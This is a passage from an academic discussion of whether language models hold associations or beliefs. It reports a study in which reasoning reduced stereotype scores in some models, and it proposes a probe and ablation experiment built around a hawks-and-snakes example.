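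The argument also has a gap. The second premise is that *only* extinction and counterconditioning directly change a model's transitions. If chatting changes them in some third way, the premise is false, whether or not that way is rational. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that chatting doesn't change the transitions, because the weights stay fixed. But then their argument would apply only to stored links, not to how the model thinks during a conversation.

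Because a model's weights are fixed between conversations, even a very good argument about toucans leaves the stored link between TOUCAN and GREEN unchanged for the next conversation. And a model that changes its answer when given a reason may not be responding to the reason's content. In the experiments by Schouten and colleagues, even random characters changed the scores of truth probes. So chatting may sometimes be rational modulation, but researchers have to show this case by case.

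An order gap wouldn't refute Gottlieb and colleagues, because they accept that associations can be asymmetric. Finding a complete proposition in the hidden states wouldn't either, because a thinker could move from one proposition to another by association. For example, someone who always goes to the pub at ten might think "I should go to the pub" whenever they notice it is ten, without inferring one from the other.

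### Step-by-step reasoning and biased associations

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their weights stay fixed while they do this, so they are useful for testing whether thinking alone can change a biased response.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test by Bai and colleagues, in which a score of 1 means that every choice follows the stereotype and 0 means no bias. They ran it 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

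| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Average | 0.488 | 0.299 |

The drops for GPT and Claude were large and statistically significant, while those for Gemini and Llama were not. The Claude and Gemini results are the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. The researchers prompted Llama to think step by step but also not to include any additional text, which left it no room to write out its reasoning.

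Claude's score for linking men with careers and women with family fell from 0.995 to 0.028. Its scores on some other topics went past zero. Its score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, meaning it gave most of the pleasant words to "fat" and most of the unpleasant ones to "thin". This looks more like correcting for a stereotype than losing an association.

Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social meaning. "Restore" and "cause" are both fairly neutral, and the models did not rate words like "restore" significantly more or less positively than words like "cause". But we tend to restore good things, such as peace, and cause bad ones, such as damage. The models paired words like "restore" with pleasant words and words like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change this pairing ($p = 0.31$), and the scores for GPT and Claude even rose slightly with reasoning.

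If reasoning generally replaced associations with considered judgements, it should have reduced both social and non-social bias. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning instead brings in values that developers emphasised in training, such as avoiding stereotypes. That is plausible, but the models also had no reason to change the non-social pairings, because putting "restore" with "joy" is neither unfair nor false. A model that responded to reasons might therefore produce the same pattern.

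A better comparison would use a misleading association that isn't social. For example, many people associate a camel's hump with water, although it stores fat. If reasoning reduced that association too, trained values about social groups couldn't explain the reduction. The experiments gave the models time to reason but didn't supply a particular reason, so they don't show what caused the reduction.

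### Combining the two tests

Order shows whether a probe distinguishes the roles in a claim, and reasons show whether the model treats the claim as something that evidence can count against. Researchers could test both at once with a reason that bears on only one order. They could do this with the following steps:

1. They choose two concepts from the same category and a relation that could hold in either order, such as hawks and snakes with "hunt".
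2. They use a truth probe, trained on other subjects, to score "Hawks on this island hunt snakes" and "Snakes on this island hunt hawks", and calculate the order gap.
3. They put a reason before each sentence, such as "Hawks on this island eat nothing but fruit". This counts against the first claim and says nothing about the second.
4. They measure the order gap again.

Here are some invented scores for a model that responds to the content of the reason:

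| Text before the test sentence | Hawks hunt snakes | Snakes hunt hawks | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hawks on this island eat nothing but fruit | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| It is a myth that hawks on this island eat nothing but fruit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fruit is the only thing that hawks on this island eat | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hawks on this island nest in tall trees | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

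The change from the first row to the second isn't enough, because the reason mentions hawks but not snakes, which alone could affect the two orders differently. The third and fourth rows apply the two conditions Madva proposes, that denying the reason should remove its effect and that rewording it should not. The last row checks that mentioning hawks has no effect by itself.

The main measure is the gap after the denied reason minus the gap after the stated one:

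$$E = G_{\text{denied}} - G_{\text{stated}}$$

In the example, $E = 0.5 - (-0.1) = 0.6$. A probe that responded only to which concepts the text mentions would give about the same gap both times, so $E$ would be close to zero. If FRUIT only made HUNT less active, the scores for both orders should fall by similar amounts, and the gap would again stay roughly the same.

Researchers should also test the reverse case, in which the snakes eat only fruit and $E$ should have the opposite sign. For a symmetric relation such as "live near", any reason to reject one order is also a reason to reject the other. If the text says that the hawks live only on the mountain and the snakes only on the coast, both "Hawks live near snakes" and "Snakes live near hawks" should score low.

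To test stored links instead, researchers could train one copy of the model on many wordings of the reason and another on many wordings of its denial, then score the test sentences with no text before them. Both sets of training text would mention hawks and fruit equally often, and neither would mention snakes, so extinction should affect both copies similarly. If the order gap shrinks only in the copy trained on the reason, the model has responded to the text's meaning. This test would also answer the objection about fixed weights, because training changes the weights.

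Ablation can then show whether the model uses what the probe detects. Researchers could ask whether a snake on the island needs to hide from hawks. Normally, the reason about fruit should change the answer from yes to no. If removing the probe vector prevents that change but removing a random vector doesn't, the model was probably using that part of its hidden state to get from the reason to the answer. If the answer still changes without the probe vector, the model can get from the reason to the answer another way, and the order gap may have played no part.
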